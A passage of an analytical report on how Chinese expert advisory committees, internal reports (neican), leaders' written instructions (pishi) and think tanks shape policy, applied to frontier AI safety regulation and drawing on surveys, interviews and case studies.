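# How much Chinese expert advisory bodies shape frontier AI safety policy

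## How experts advise the Chinese state, and what counts as influence

Chinese ministries and party bodies take advice from many scientists, engineers and policy scholars. They seat these experts on committees, commission papers from them, invite them to lecture and sometimes let them draft the rules. Several of the best-known advisers on artificial intelligence warn of catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of very large harm from advanced AI. The harm could come through misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a pathogen, or through loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The warnings mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

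Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The cause has since gained prominent backers: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Carnegie calls them policy entrepreneurs, people who use their time, standing and contacts to get a policy adopted. All three are involved in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Outsiders disagree about what this amounts to, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, asks whether CnAISDA reflects a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk". The answer depends on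 what the state could have done in response to the advice, and on how to tell whether it acted because of the advice.

### Who decides

The Communist Party stands above the state in law and in practice. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places all legislation under the party's leadership. Ultimate power rests with the Politburo Standing Committee, which had seven members in 2022, with Xi Jinping as general secretary. USCC's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), a chapter by a commission that reports to the US Congress, concludes that Xi has moved decisions from government bodies to party commissions, and that policymaking has become less consultative than it was under his predecessors.

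In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) found few signs that Xi had personally shaped the country's AI rules. State media had not described him as directing them, as they often do in other fields, and Sheehan could often trace provisions back to academics and think tanks. Xi's speeches set a direction, and no official will adopt something that contradicts his stated wishes, but people could argue within those limits. Sheehan was writing in mid-2023, when the rules dealt mostly with online content. Rules on frontier models affect national power more directly, so there may be less room for argument about them.

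Below the party leadership, the State Council runs the government through its ministries and agencies. The two that matter most here are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The CAC, which regulates the internet, has written most of the country's AI rules so far. MIIT both promotes and regulates the technology industry, so it has some reason to hesitate over costly requirements. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws. Sheehan describes the whole process as a "policy funnel" in which ministries turn a wide debate into a few rules.

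### The forms advice takes

An expert advisory committee is a standing group of experts that a ministry or other state body appoints to advise it. That body, the committee's sponsoring agency, picks the members, sets their tasks and is the first to receive their advice, which may go no further.

Experts also advise officials through internal reports (*neican* or *zhuanbao*), which are short, confidential policy memos. According to The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, these reports reach decision-makers directly, without passing up through the bureaucracy. *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022), which draws on interviews with officials and scholars, says a report is normally no more than about 6,000 words long. Each report sets out a problem, a remedy and who should act. The party's Central General Office selects reports and edits them into classified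 journals for the leadership.

In *Does academic opinion matter?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, Zhao and Ke Xiao count 44,874 reports that Chinese universities submitted in 2021, about five times the 8,878 submitted in 2012. Official bodies accepted 21,967 of the 2021 reports, but acceptance means only that an office took the report in. The figures come from a humanities and social science database, so they may miss much of what AI scientists send.

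People who write internal reports hope to receive a written instruction (*pishi*), which is a leader's handwritten comment on the report. The comment conveys the leader's attitude, as China Media Project's *Written Comments* explains, and it may also approve a course of action and name the officials who should carry it out. The matter then gets priority. Few reports receive such a comment. An official told Zhao that the "core leader" comments on a few hundred of the tens of thousands that reach the Central General Office each year. The effect also depends heavily on the phrasing. One scholar had received two written instructions. The first told officials to pass the report to a named comrade and have a named department deal with it, and an investigation quickly followed. The other asked that the relevant departments get a copy "to study", and it had little effect.

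Experts also advise leaders in person at study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders. At these sessions, held several times a year, a scholar usually lectures and Xi then speaks. State media publish a summary of Xi's remarks but almost nothing of the lecture, so outsiders have to guess what the scholar advised. In the summary of a 2025 session on AI, Xi called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, rated this as far more specific than the language of a 2018 session. The published summaries do not show who was responsible for the change.

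Another channel is the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly of about two thousand prominent people that meets in Beijing every March. Its members, who include scientists and company founders, may submit proposals. The ministry concerned must reply to each proposal but does not have to adopt it.

Advisers have the most control over wording when they help write the text. Article 39 of the National People's Congress' Legislation Law requires a meeting to hear experts' opinions when a bill on a specialised subject needs a feasibility assessment, and the results go to the Standing Committee. Article 57 allows drafters to invite experts to help with a draft, or to hand the whole draft to experts or a research institute. Neither article obliges legislators to keep what the experts wrote. Sheehan found that the CAC also often used scholars from think tanks attached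 to other ministries to help draft its own rules.

Standards committees are technical bodies in which engineers, academics and officials write specifications for an industry. One of them issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers see the dangers, with growing concern over the abuse of open-source models and over loss of control. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that China's main AI standards body has since set up a working group on AI safety. Experts come closer to writing policy themselves in these committees than almost anywhere else, but most of what the committees produce is voluntary.

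### The ladder of outcomes

The table ranks the possible outcomes of advice from the weakest, such as a sentence in a speech, to the strongest, such as a fine.

| Outcome | Who is behind it | Does it bind an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A leader or official | No |
| Party document | The Central Committee or another party body | No, although officials and party members must follow it |
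| Plan or framework | The State Council, a ministry or a standards body | No |
| Voluntary standard | A standards body | No, unless a rule or a contract makes it compulsory |
| Mandatory standard | National authorities | Yes |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries | Yes, within limits that higher law sets |
| State Council regulation | The State Council, by an order the premier signs | Yes |
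| Law | The legislature, by an order the president signs | Yes, where its clauses impose duties |
| Enforcement | Regulators, police and courts | Yes, and ignoring the duty now has a cost |

Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) makes mandatory standards compulsory, while the state merely "encourages" the use of recommended ones. Under that article, only national standards can be mandatory, so all industry and local standards are voluntary. According to a summary in China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law*, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. At that level and above, the outcome can be a binding rule, one that someone must obey and an authority can enforce.

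Ministries have less freedom than the table may suggest. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule may add to the obligations of citizens or organisations only if a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order provides grounds for it. So even if its experts convinced it, a ministry would need such grounds to oblige developers to test their models for knowledge of pathogens, for example. If the subject falls to two or more ministries, Article 92 requires either a joint rule or a State Council regulation, so the experts' own ministry is not the only one that must be persuaded. A law takes longer, because the Standing Committee generally deliberates on a bill at three meetings before it votes and normally publishes the draft for at least thirty days of comment.

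High formal status does not guarantee that a measure imposes new obligations. Legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but *AI Safety in China #23* pointed out that it introduced no new legal requirements. Measures with lower status can matter more than they seem to, because officials treat a party document as a cue to start drafting, and a regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice by using it as a checklist when approving products.

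Written instructions are not counted as a separate level of influence. They direct officials to act, and the outcome is whatever those officials then issue. If officials only hold a consultation, make a statement or set up a new body, and nobody's obligations change, the result is symbolic engagement. A symbolic step can prepare the way for a binding one, but many do not, and it is hard to tell at the time which will.

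### One word for safety and security

Official titles are a poor guide to the dangers a text covers, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attackers or from threats to the state). *ChinAI #343*, a translation of a report by a think tank under the MIIT, uses "safety/security" in its title. Sheehan notes that a form developers must complete for the CAC could be translated as a "security" or a "safety" self-assessment.

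In practice, the word *anquan* often covers political content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft Chinese national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to the translators' note, the standard addresses some cybersecurity concerns but is mainly about keeping models from producing material the party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of the party's monopoly on power. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that key aspects of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. That is a political judgment, but it rests on a sound observation. A minister who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of censorship or of runaway systems, and only the detailed provisions will show which.

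### When advice has made a difference

Strictly, expert advice has influence when the state does something it would not have done without that advice, or would have done later or in another form. Nobody can rerun the decision without the experts, so the evidence is always indirect, but four tests help in assessing it.

1. Timing: the experts spoke first. If they spoke only after the decision, they did not cause it. Passing this test proves little, since people comment on most things before they happen.
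2. Wording: the official text carries a phrase or provision that is distinctively theirs. A general call for AI *anquan* is useless here, because everyone makes it. An odd threshold or an unusual procedure is much better evidence.
3. Motive: the sponsoring agency had no prior reason to want the measure. If a rule brings a ministry new powers or a bigger budget, or answers a scandal it already had to deal with, the ministry may have needed no persuading.
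4. Testimony: people who drafted the text say that the advice mattered. This comes closest to direct evidence, and it is the hardest to get.

Officials' intentions are hard to study. Chen (2022) interviewed 67 people for a doctoral thesis, *Experts and the science-policy interface in China's climate policy*, but only two of them held government posts. Officials are often reluctant to talk or not free to, so Chen relied mainly on documents for what they intended. It helped that some of the experts had worked inside ministries on temporary transfer. Drafters occasionally write about their work. In *Ghostwriters of Reform*, Zhao Shukai looks back on four decades of writing official documents on rural policy. Such memoirs come late, though, and a comparable one on AI policy is unlikely soon.

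Chen also rates influence on a five-level scale, on which experts can score high at one stage of a policy and low at another. This seems right, because experts may put a subject on the agenda but have no say in the rule, or the reverse.

Timing alone cannot show that experts influenced a policy. Suppose that in March a laboratory outside China reports that a chatbot has given a student workable instructions for making a dangerous virus. In April, five Chinese professors send a ministry an internal report urging that developers test every new model for such knowledge before release. In June, the ministry publishes a draft rule that requires exactly this. But the ministry's officials read the same news in March. If they began drafting that week, the rule would have appeared in June even without the professors' report, and the visible order of events would be the same.

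Suppose the April report also proposed that developers keep the test results for six years and send a copy to a provincial disease-control laboratory, that no official had suggested either requirement, and that the June draft contains both. The advice then probably influenced those two provisions, though not the existence of the rule. The motive test still counts against the professors having brought about the rule itself, because a ministry alarmed by the news had reason enough to act. If a drafter later remembers taking the two provisions from the report, that is about the best evidence of influence one can expect.

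### Secrecy, self-promotion and selection

Real cases are harder to interpret than invented ones. Zhao notes that officials classify the submission, editing and circulation of internal reports, as well as the contents of leaders' written instructions. According to The China Story, more highly classified material has fewer readers, and top-secret material goes mainly to Politburo members and provincial party secretaries. An expert's first public warning may therefore come months after a private one, which makes the timing test less reliable.

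Secrecy also weakens the wording test. RAND researchers studied *tifa*, the set phrases in which party leaders announce their assessments and policies. Leaders debate these phrases in internal channels and publish them once they have reached at least the appearance of consensus. So a well-connected scholar who uses a new phrase shortly before it appears in an official document may have coined it, or may only have heard it early. Secrecy also hides successful advice, so a missing paper trail does not show that experts failed to influence policy.

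Self-promotion leads outsiders to overestimate experts' influence. Zhao found that some Chinese research institutions paid up to 100,000 yuan for a report that received a written instruction from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, at a time when the average academic earned 90,000 to 120,000 yuan a year. In appraisals, such an instruction counts for roughly as much as an article in a top-quartile journal. Scholars and their institutes therefore have a strong incentive to publicize that a leader has commented on their work, and nobody publicizes the reports that got no response. Because the comment itself is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it was an order to a named department or a polite request "to study".

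Finally, a sponsoring agency appoints its own advisers and can choose people who already agree with it. Their advice will then closely match policy whether or not they influence it. Rewards can have the same effect without any change of personnel. Zhao reports that growing numbers of academics adjust their subjects and their thinking to what party leaders need, and that the Central General Office accepts only topics the leaders favour. Some apparent expert influence may therefore be experts adapting to policy. The best evidence of influence comes from cases in which an adviser was on record against a ministry's position, or well ahead of it, before the ministry changed its position.

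## What surveys and large samples show about expert advice

Researchers who start from a full list of committees, proposals or think tanks avoid part of the bias created by experts' self-promotion, because the list includes failures too. But their data cover only what can be counted, and influence on policy is hard to count.

### 178 national committees

A 2021 study covers 178 expert advisory committees that ministries and other bodies directly under the State Council had set up by 2019. The researchers searched government websites for three Chinese phrases that usually appear in the names of such committees. They then gathered the material they could find on each one, including decrees, charters, press releases and members' biographies. Two assistants coded this material for who chaired the committee, who spoke at its meetings and what it advised on. The list is incomplete because some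 older committees have no online record or disappeared from the web when the government merged their ministry into another, and because the search did not include committees that advise party bodies.

The sponsoring agencies chose chairs and members mostly from outside their own staff. About 22% of the chairs came from the sponsoring agency and 21% from other government agencies, while 44% came from universities, academies and research institutes. These institutions also supplied more than half of the members in over 82% of the committees. The researchers call them "non-governmental", but the label is loose, since they include state universities and the national academies, and government departments subsidise them.

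About 77% of the committees advised on how to carry out policies, while about 34% advised on strategies and plans. A committee could do both, and 20% also advised on technical standards. Ministries seem to typically consult their committees on how to act after they have already decided to do so. On catastrophic AI risk, this would mean asking experts how to test a model for dangerous knowledge, rather than whether to require developers to run such tests.

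The committees' own rules, where they exist, support the same conclusion. Fewer than a third of the committees had a charter, and fewer still had put one online. Under the by-law at the National Forestry Bureau, the bureau's head chaired the committee, proposed its tasks and approved its work plan. The Ministry of Health gave the food safety committee its agenda, timetable and data. Members of that committee decided what their assessments said, and a regulation shielded the committee from interference by other agencies, but they had little control over what they examined.

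Reports of committee meetings are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers found 71 cases of officials giving speeches at meetings, but only 27 in which the published reports covered the members' advice. These numbers mostly reflect what ministries like to publicise, because ministries write the press releases and some committees require members to keep discussions confidential. Members could argue frankly in private without the public record showing it, so the gap is poor evidence that officials talk and experts only listen. Some committees may hardly meet. The ethnic education committee's charter requires a full meeting every year, but the researchers found no report of any since its founding in 2014.

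Sponsoring agencies do not always appoint people who agree. Members of the birth-policy committee contradicted one another in public, and experts left out of the biosafety committee openly criticized it. According to the study, though, agencies that preferred the status quo often ignored the dissent. *Managing national expert and advisory committees in the Chinese policy advisory system* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2025) similarly found that the rules are mostly designed to let committees offer alternatives to existing policy, but that in practice their management has often failed to keep the right balance.

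### What officials promised in Hainan

None of this shows what officials do with the advice, because ministries rarely publish their answers. The island province of Hainan is an exception. It has a provincial version of the advisory assembly that meets in Beijing every March. Government departments must answer each proposal from its delegates within five months, and Hainan was the only province to put the answers online. Wiebrecht (2024), in *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences*, randomly sampled 2,473 of the 5,446 proposals that delegates submitted between 2005 and 2019. One proposal often makes several suggestions, so the sample contained 9,589 suggestions.

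Three coders graded the reply to each suggestion from one to five. A five meant the department had already done what the delegate wanted, or said how and when it would. For example, the reply to a delegate who asked for traffic lights at a junction got a five because the city had put them up before the Spring Festival. A four meant the department expressed support in vague terms such as "strengthen" or "explore". A three meant it wanted to study the matter further, a two meant it liked the idea but had no money, and a one meant it rejected the idea. Most replies were fours.

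Wiebrecht tested three hypotheses about which proposals departments answer favourably: those that display expertise, those from academics and professionals such as doctors and lawyers (regardless of how much expertise the proposal displays), and those from trusted elites, meaning officials, party members and the conference's own leadership. To measure expertise, Wiebrecht checked whether a proposal cited statistics, counted its references to existing laws and calculated how varied its vocabulary was. These are weak signs of expertise, since a delegate can quote a figure without understanding the subject, but they can be applied to proposals on any topic.

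The table shows how each feature changed the odds of a five, the closest thing in the data to a firm commitment. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The percentages are converted from Wiebrecht's coefficients, which come from a model that covers 5,459 suggestions and accounts for the delegates' characteristics.

| Feature | Change in the odds of a firm commitment | Statistical support |
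|---|---|---|
| Proposal cites statistics | +17% | Weak |
| Each reference to an existing law | +8% | Moderate |
| Author is an academic, not an official | −23% | Weak |
| Author is a professional, not an official | +5% | None |
| Author is an entrepreneur, not an official | +3% | None |
| Author is a party member | +11% | None |
| Author belongs to the conference's leadership | +51% | Strong |

If a proposal had a 20% chance of receiving a firm commitment, adding statistics would raise that chance to about 23%. If the proposal had no statistics but its author belonged to the conference's leadership, the chance would be about 27%.

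Displaying expertise helped only slightly. The effect of statistics is larger (+25%) and better supported in a model that omits the delegates' characteristics and covers 9,349 suggestions, including those from groups such as the minor political parties. It is not statistically significant in another model that includes those characteristics and uses the whole five-point scale. The effect of citing laws persisted in all the main models.

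Academics did somewhat worse than officials, the opposite of what Wiebrecht expected. One possible reason is that Hainan's universities are relatively weak. Fewer than half of the academics' proposals cited evidence, and only a third referred to laws. But missing evidence and legal references cannot fully explain the result, because the model already controls for both.

The leadership consists of the chair, the vice-chairs, the general secretary and the standing committee. Wiebrecht suspects these leaders do well because they help set the agenda by choosing the year's key topics and scheduling special investigations. Party membership alone brought no detectable advantage.

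Before 2013, the signs of expertise made no apparent difference. Under Xi, most of them did, and academics were no longer at a general disadvantage, but the leadership's advantage also appeared only then. These findings seem to conflict with the US congressional commission's view that policymaking has become less consultative under Xi. Both could be right, since a provincial department may take more care over a well-argued request about schools while the top leadership consults fewer people on large questions.

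Technical departments were the most receptive. Statistics helped especially with the water, agriculture and environment departments, and academics did comparatively well with forestry, agriculture, and science and technology. The public security bureau, the supervision department and the poverty office were generally less open, regardless of who wrote to them or what evidence the writer gave. If ministries in Beijing behave the same way, experts on frontier AI would find the MIIT more receptive than the security services. But the sample includes 85 departments, and Wiebrecht lists only some of those with significant results. With so many combinations to test, a few would look significant by chance.

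The largest limitation is that the grades are based on departments' written replies. Unless a reply described finished work, a grade of five reflects a promise, and Wiebrecht did not check whether departments kept their promises. Delegates rate the replies, and the ratings feed into officials' performance reviews, so officials have an incentive to sound helpful. But a department that makes a specific promise may later have to account for it. As Wiebrecht acknowledges, the replies also do not show whether a department had already wanted to take the action it described.

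Some proposals clearly lead to policy. In 2017 a delegate in Guangzhou proposed including disabled people in family-based pension services. The civil affairs bureau drafted a plan, and the finance bureau and the district governments approved it. But this is one case from another province, and no one knows how common such cases are.

### Knowledge, rank and personal ties

Another approach is to survey the people who run think tanks. Zhu's *Does “Revolving Door” Matter?* reports on a 2004 national survey that sent a questionnaire to 1,124 registered policy research institutes and received 288 usable responses. On average, each institute had received 1.13 written instructions from government leaders. Government-sponsored institutes averaged 1.56, and university institutes 0.60. The spread was so wide that a few institutes must have received many instructions while most received one or none.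 Institutes averaged about six invitations to government seminars, which were evidently much easier to get than written instructions.

Zhu combined the instructions and invitations into a single index of influence on decision-makers and looked for what predicted it. The results, in standard deviations of that index, give some weight to each of the usual suspects:

- **Knowledge.** Institutes whose head had a doctorate scored 0.43 higher than those whose head had a bachelor's degree or less. A master's degree made no clear difference.
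- **Personal ties.** A head whose circle of acquaintances among officials and journalists was one standard deviation larger scored 0.25 higher. Memberships and part-time posts in other organisations helped too.
- **Official rank.** Institutes below the "division" level, a middling grade in the Chinese bureaucracy, scored 0.37 lower than those at that level. A higher grade brought no clear further gain.

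The whole model, with these and several other factors, explains only about a fifth of the variation between institutes. It is also unclear whether personal ties lead to influence or result from it. Some institute heads may know many officials because the government already listens to them, for example at ministry seminars, where they would meet officials.

Zhu mainly asked whether Chinese think tanks benefit from hiring people from other sectors, especially government, as American ones are supposed to, and found that they did not. Former officials brought no more influence than other hires, and heads who had changed sectors had smaller networks than those who had not. Zhu argues that connections in China depend largely on the post, so they fade when someone leaves it, and that many who leave already had few connections or were close to retirement. This is a reason for Western readers to be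 cautious about assuming that a Chinese AI expert described as a "former vice minister" has access. But few of the institute heads in the survey can have been that senior, and the finding may not apply to people who were.

The survey is also more than twenty years old. MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises* describes how, since 2013, Beijing has tied think tanks more closely to the party-state's programme, asked them to actively support official policy and left less room for critical debate. Rank and ties could well matter more now than they did in 2004.

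A newer study appears to confirm this. 楊 and 張 (2025), in *中國智庫對粵港澳大灣區政策規劃影響力的研究*, examined the influence of 221 think tanks on the plan for the Greater Bay Area, which links Hong Kong and Macau with nine cities in Guangdong. Think tanks whose head held ministerial rank or higher scored about six times as high on "decision influence" as otherwise similar ones. Having a head with a doctorate did not raise the score and may have lowered it.

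But 楊 and 張 measure decision influence by how many times a think tank appeared in coverage of the Bay Area in 38 party newspapers between January 2018 and June 2020. They defend this measure by arguing that party newspapers also pass material to officials as internal reports. However, the central authorities published the plan in February 2019, so more than half of that period came after the decision. Much of the coverage may have been think tanks explaining or praising an existing plan, and newspapers may understandably prefer to quote people of ministerial rank for that. The estimates are also unstable. Taken literally, they imply that a national top-tier think tank gets over three hundred times as many mentions as a comparable university institute.

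The newspaper measure goes back to *智库影响力及其影响机理研究* (陈 and 孟, 2015), which compared 39 think tanks and found that larger ones had more influence, in part because they produced more. Zhu has since led a team at Tsinghua University that works with social media data. The team's index, introduced in *Big Data Report on Chinese Think Tanks* (朱, 赵 and colleagues, 2017), ranks think tanks by their reach on WeChat and Weibo. The index is useful for measuring fame, but it would not capture a confidential memo to a minister.

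### Counting written instructions

Written instructions (*pishi*) are closer to real decisions than newspaper mentions are, and newspapers report some of them. For their 2020 paper *府际结构下领导注意力的议题分配与优先*, 陶 and 初 collected 146,250 news items from 2001 to 2017 that contained the word *pishi*. They used a computer to sort the relevant items by topic and checked random samples by hand. The resulting dataset has 9,603 entries for premiers, 8,014 for provincial governors and 6,830 for mayors. An instruction that several newspapers reported may appear more than once.

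Economic management took the largest share of the premiers' instructions, at 13.2%, followed by domestic commerce at 12.8% and the environment at 10.7%. Science and technology, a separate category, stayed below 7% at every level of government. About 87% of the premiers' attention stayed on the same topics from one year to the next. The largest shifts came in 2004 and 2013, soon after new governments had taken office, so the best time for experts to raise a new subject may be just after a change of government.

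These counts measure what leaders paid attention to, or wanted the public to see them paying attention to. 陶 and 初 point out that only some instructions are published, and that publishing them helps build legitimacy. The data also don't show what prompted each instruction, which may have been an event such as a mine explosion rather than expert advice.

Universities, by contrast, keep records that start from the expert. One institute at Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics lists leaders' written instructions (under the heading *领导批示*) among the research achievements on its website, next to papers and prizes. Such a list links instructions to reports, but it leaves out reports that received no instruction. Calculating a success rate would require matching all reports against all instructions, which only the party and government offices that handle them could do.

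### Secret advice and rare decisions

These samples of public material lean towards routine matters such as water, roads and schools, and away from national security, because advice on sensitive subjects is less likely to reach a website or a newspaper. War on the Rocks lists briefings to the Politburo and secondments to government among the channels for foreign policy scholars, and neither would show up in a count of committees or proposals. It is hard to say which way these gaps bias the results, because experts may be franker and more persuasive in secret, or the leadership may listen to them less when the stakes are high.

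Averages also hide the effect of experts on rare, important decisions. If experts made no difference to 9,580 of the Hainan suggestions but decided the other nine, and those nine mattered more than all the rest together, the average effect would be close to zero and a reader would wrongly conclude that expertise was useless. Experts could just as easily help a little on thousands of low-stakes requests and have no say in the few high-stakes ones. Requiring every frontier AI developer to get a licence, or to halt training when a model fails a test, would be a rare, high-stakes decision. It might come up once in a decade, and the party leadership would make it rather than a provincial bureau.

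The data include no case of that kind. The think-tank survey dates from 2004, the newspaper count of instructions ends in 2017, and the committee list and the Hainan replies end in 2019, when only a small circle of Chinese scientists was discussing catastrophic AI risk.

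## What interviews and fieldwork show about how advice reaches leaders

Zhao interviewed 18 people for a study of internal reports: six officials who compile reports in city and provincial party offices, nine scholars and three university administrators. Zhao found them through personal contacts and referrals. Their accounts and other researchers' interviews with staff of the party's Central General Office together trace a report's route from the first request to the leader's desk.

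### Who asks for a report

Before Xi took power, few scholars outside party and government institutes wrote internal reports. One scholar told Zhao that a ministry asked her in 2013 to turn one of her books into a 3,000-word report. She was busy and told the ministry to do it itself, not realising that it wanted an internal report. Politburo members have since written instructions on several of her reports.

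Party offices turned to academics because their own sources were unreliable. Local governments stopped reporters from sending bad news to Beijing, and ministries' research institutes tended to favour their ministries' interests. The Central General Office also ranks local party committees by the reports they contribute, and a low rank can hurt a local leader's chances of promotion. Local committees in turn press their departments for reports. In Yinchuan, a regional capital in the north-west, every department must submit at least 20 items a month, and meeting that quota earns it 20 points. An item that the Central General Office accepts earns 25 points, and a written instruction from a central leader earns 30.

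Officials therefore identify the leading researchers in a field, arrange to meet them and try to keep them writing reports for years. Officials from Hangzhou and Beijing recruit in each other's cities. Shenzhen's party office accepts reports from anyone, and its editors score them against secret standards. A province, a city and the state news agency Xinhua may all approach the same sought-after scholar, who can choose between them.

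According to MERICS, leaders use written instructions to order research on a particular topic, sometimes with funding. They may want a study of urban transport, or background for a speech or a meeting with foreigners. Experts also write reports on their own initiative, as China Media Project notes. The difference matters for judging influence because a commissioned report reaches a leader who is already interested in the subject. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a report was commissioned.

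### Where most reports stop

Because internal reports are short, they leave out a great deal. According to Zhao, they need not review other research or provide supporting evidence, whereas a report to the national social science office can run to 150,000 words. A leader may therefore read a firm recommendation without learning that other experts dispute it. This omission is serious for catastrophic AI risk, because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

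Local offices then decide what to forward. Tsai (2026) describes this screening in *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, a chapter of *Reshaping the State*. The Central General Office limits how much each province may send. Guangxi's office can normally report only two items a day, so its staff choose the most important and urgent. They have to weigh a warning about a danger that may be years away against that day's emergencies.

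Some advice bypasses the usual hierarchy. In 2017 the Central General Office had more than 200 direct reporting points in local departments, companies and schools. Elite think tanks also report to it directly. Leaders also correspond privately with people they have met during their careers, including farmers, teachers and intellectuals, and the office's staff are not allowed to open those letters. A scientist with such a connection may not need to write an internal report.

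Leaders rarely give written instructions even on reports that reach the Central General Office, and they may be doing so less often. Zhao and Ke Xiao report in Melbourne Asia Review that an interviewee described leaders as "becoming increasingly cautious" about giving them.

### What a written instruction sets in motion

If an instruction is specific, the ministry concerned often sends people to investigate. One local official told Zhao that ministries visited two or three times a year because of instructions on scholars' reports. Local governments welcome these visits as a chance to win funding and make contacts. After Xi commented on poverty in southern Jiangxi in 2011, 31 ministries sent teams there. This shows how strongly ministries can respond to an instruction, but Zhao does not connect Xi's comment with an expert's report, so it is not evidence of experts' influence.

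In 2018 Shenzhen's party office forwarded a report by a private think tank, and Xi wrote an instruction on it. According to Zhao, this helped settle the basics of the plan for the Greater Bay Area. It also strengthened Shenzhen's position within the area, so the city had good reason to forward the report.

Local offices are probably less enthusiastic about advice that goes against their own interests. Shenzhen and Hangzhou are among the top contributors of reports, and both have large AI industries. A report recommending costly limits on AI developers might have a better chance of reaching leaders through a national think tank than through either city.

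### Rewards, candour and choice of subject

In *Motivated to Be Policy Entrepreneurs*, Ye and Xue (2025) used interviews and participant observation to study why experts write internal reports. They conclude that the party's reforms since 2012 restructured the incentives inside government-funded research institutes, so that experts now write partly for money, promotion and reputation, and work on their writing skills and try new strategies. Ye and Xue call this "extrinsically motivated policy entrepreneurship", whereas people usually think of a policy entrepreneur as someone who starts with a cause and then looks for a patron.

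Zhao reports that, besides the large bonuses for instructions from the very top, some institutions paid 13,000 to 30,000 yuan for a report that the Central General Office or its State Council counterpart merely accepted. Zhao adds that since 2014, scholars have been able to use an instruction from a leader of ministerial rank or above to skip the usual evaluation of a national social science grant, which involves lengthy peer review. Since 2018, instructions have also counted towards the title of Changjiang Scholar, a national award for academics.

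The effect on candour is mixed. Secrecy helps, because the party tolerates more criticism in classified reports than in public and partly exempts their authors from its censorship rules. According to Zhao, an author whose report displeases a leader will probably suffer nothing worse than never hearing from that leader. But being ignored can now hurt an author's pay and promotion, which depend on leaders' comments. Criticising named agencies is also harder. One scholar said local officials could be irritated when someone reported their problems to Beijing, and might suggest leaving certain issues alone.

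The rewards more clearly affect which subjects authors choose, since an author gains little from a topic that leaders do not consider urgent. The rewards would have discouraged reports on loss of control when few leaders had mentioned it, and encouraged them once Xi had called for early warning and emergency response at the 2025 study session on AI. A surge of reports on AI safety after that session would therefore be weak evidence that more Chinese experts had become worried.

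Most of this evidence concerns social scientists, while many of the best-known advisers on AI are computer scientists. The incentives may be spreading to them. In 2020 the Ministry of Education gave journal articles less weight in academic evaluations and then banned cash prizes for publishing them. Zhao takes this as a sign that the party wants more reports from natural scientists too.

### Experts close to the state and far from it

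*Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* (Mokry, 2025) argues that experts' influence depends on how close they are to the state and how clearly the state signals that it wants their ideas. Experts close to the state have worked in government, sit on advisory groups, hold state grants and meet officials often. The state signals demand through policy documents, funding and leaders' speeches.

In the mid-2010s the Chinese authorities encouraged think tanks but tightened control over university scholars. In a January 2015 document, the central authorities told government bodies to publish what they needed to know, hold hearings and seminars, and explore ways of responding to think tanks' advice. Later that year the authorities selected 25 elite think tanks and promised them extra money. University scholars had enjoyed generous funding and fairly open debate since 2013, but in December 2016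 Xi demanded stricter ideological control of universities. Dismissals and disciplinary cases rose steeply from 2017. Universities restricted foreign travel and collaboration, and scrutinised publications more closely. In the list of topics for the most prestigious social science grants, the share for international studies shrank and references to party ideology became much more common.

*The construction of China's national interest* (Mokry, 2023) measures experts' influence by comparing official foreign policy statements with what experts had published since 2010. It counts a case of influence when a new idea appeared first in an expert's publication and then in an official statement with closely linked content. The table shows how the cases were distributed.

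| Expert's position and the state's signals | Scholars (36 cases) | Think tank analysts (85 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Close, state open to input | 67% | 22% |
| Close, state less open | 8% | 23% |
| Distant, state open to input | 25% | 35% |
| Distant, state less open | 0% | 19% |

Nearly all the scholars' cases date from before the tightening, and the few later ones all involve scholars close to the state. The drop may be smaller than it appears, because the earlier period was longer and ideas published near the end of the study had less time to reach an official statement. Think tanks distant from the state did better after 2015, while those close to it did about as well as before. These percentages are shares of the successes and do not account for how many ideas each group put forward, so they are not success rates.

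Mokry's main example of distant influence is the government's growing interest in reforming global economic governance. Analysts at institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, which answer to city or provincial authorities and have few formal ties to Beijing, had identified faults in the system and described how China could help change it. However, Mokry's earlier thesis lists the same reform among the policy shifts that did not appear in experts' publications. The later work may define the shift differently, but the conflict suggests that the results depend heavily on how a researcher matches texts.

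The matches vary a lot in quality. In one fairly close match, a scholar argued in 2013 that China should actively take part in drafting international rules, two years before the government adopted a similar position. But the thesis also counts as a match a 2012 overview of regional trade agreements, published seven years before the government began describing itself as more involved in regional cooperation. An article on such a common subject could easily have come first by coincidence.

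Mokry's cases also concern official rhetoric, the weakest outcome, so they do not show that distant experts can get a binding rule adopted.

### Do leaders learn, or do experts supply?

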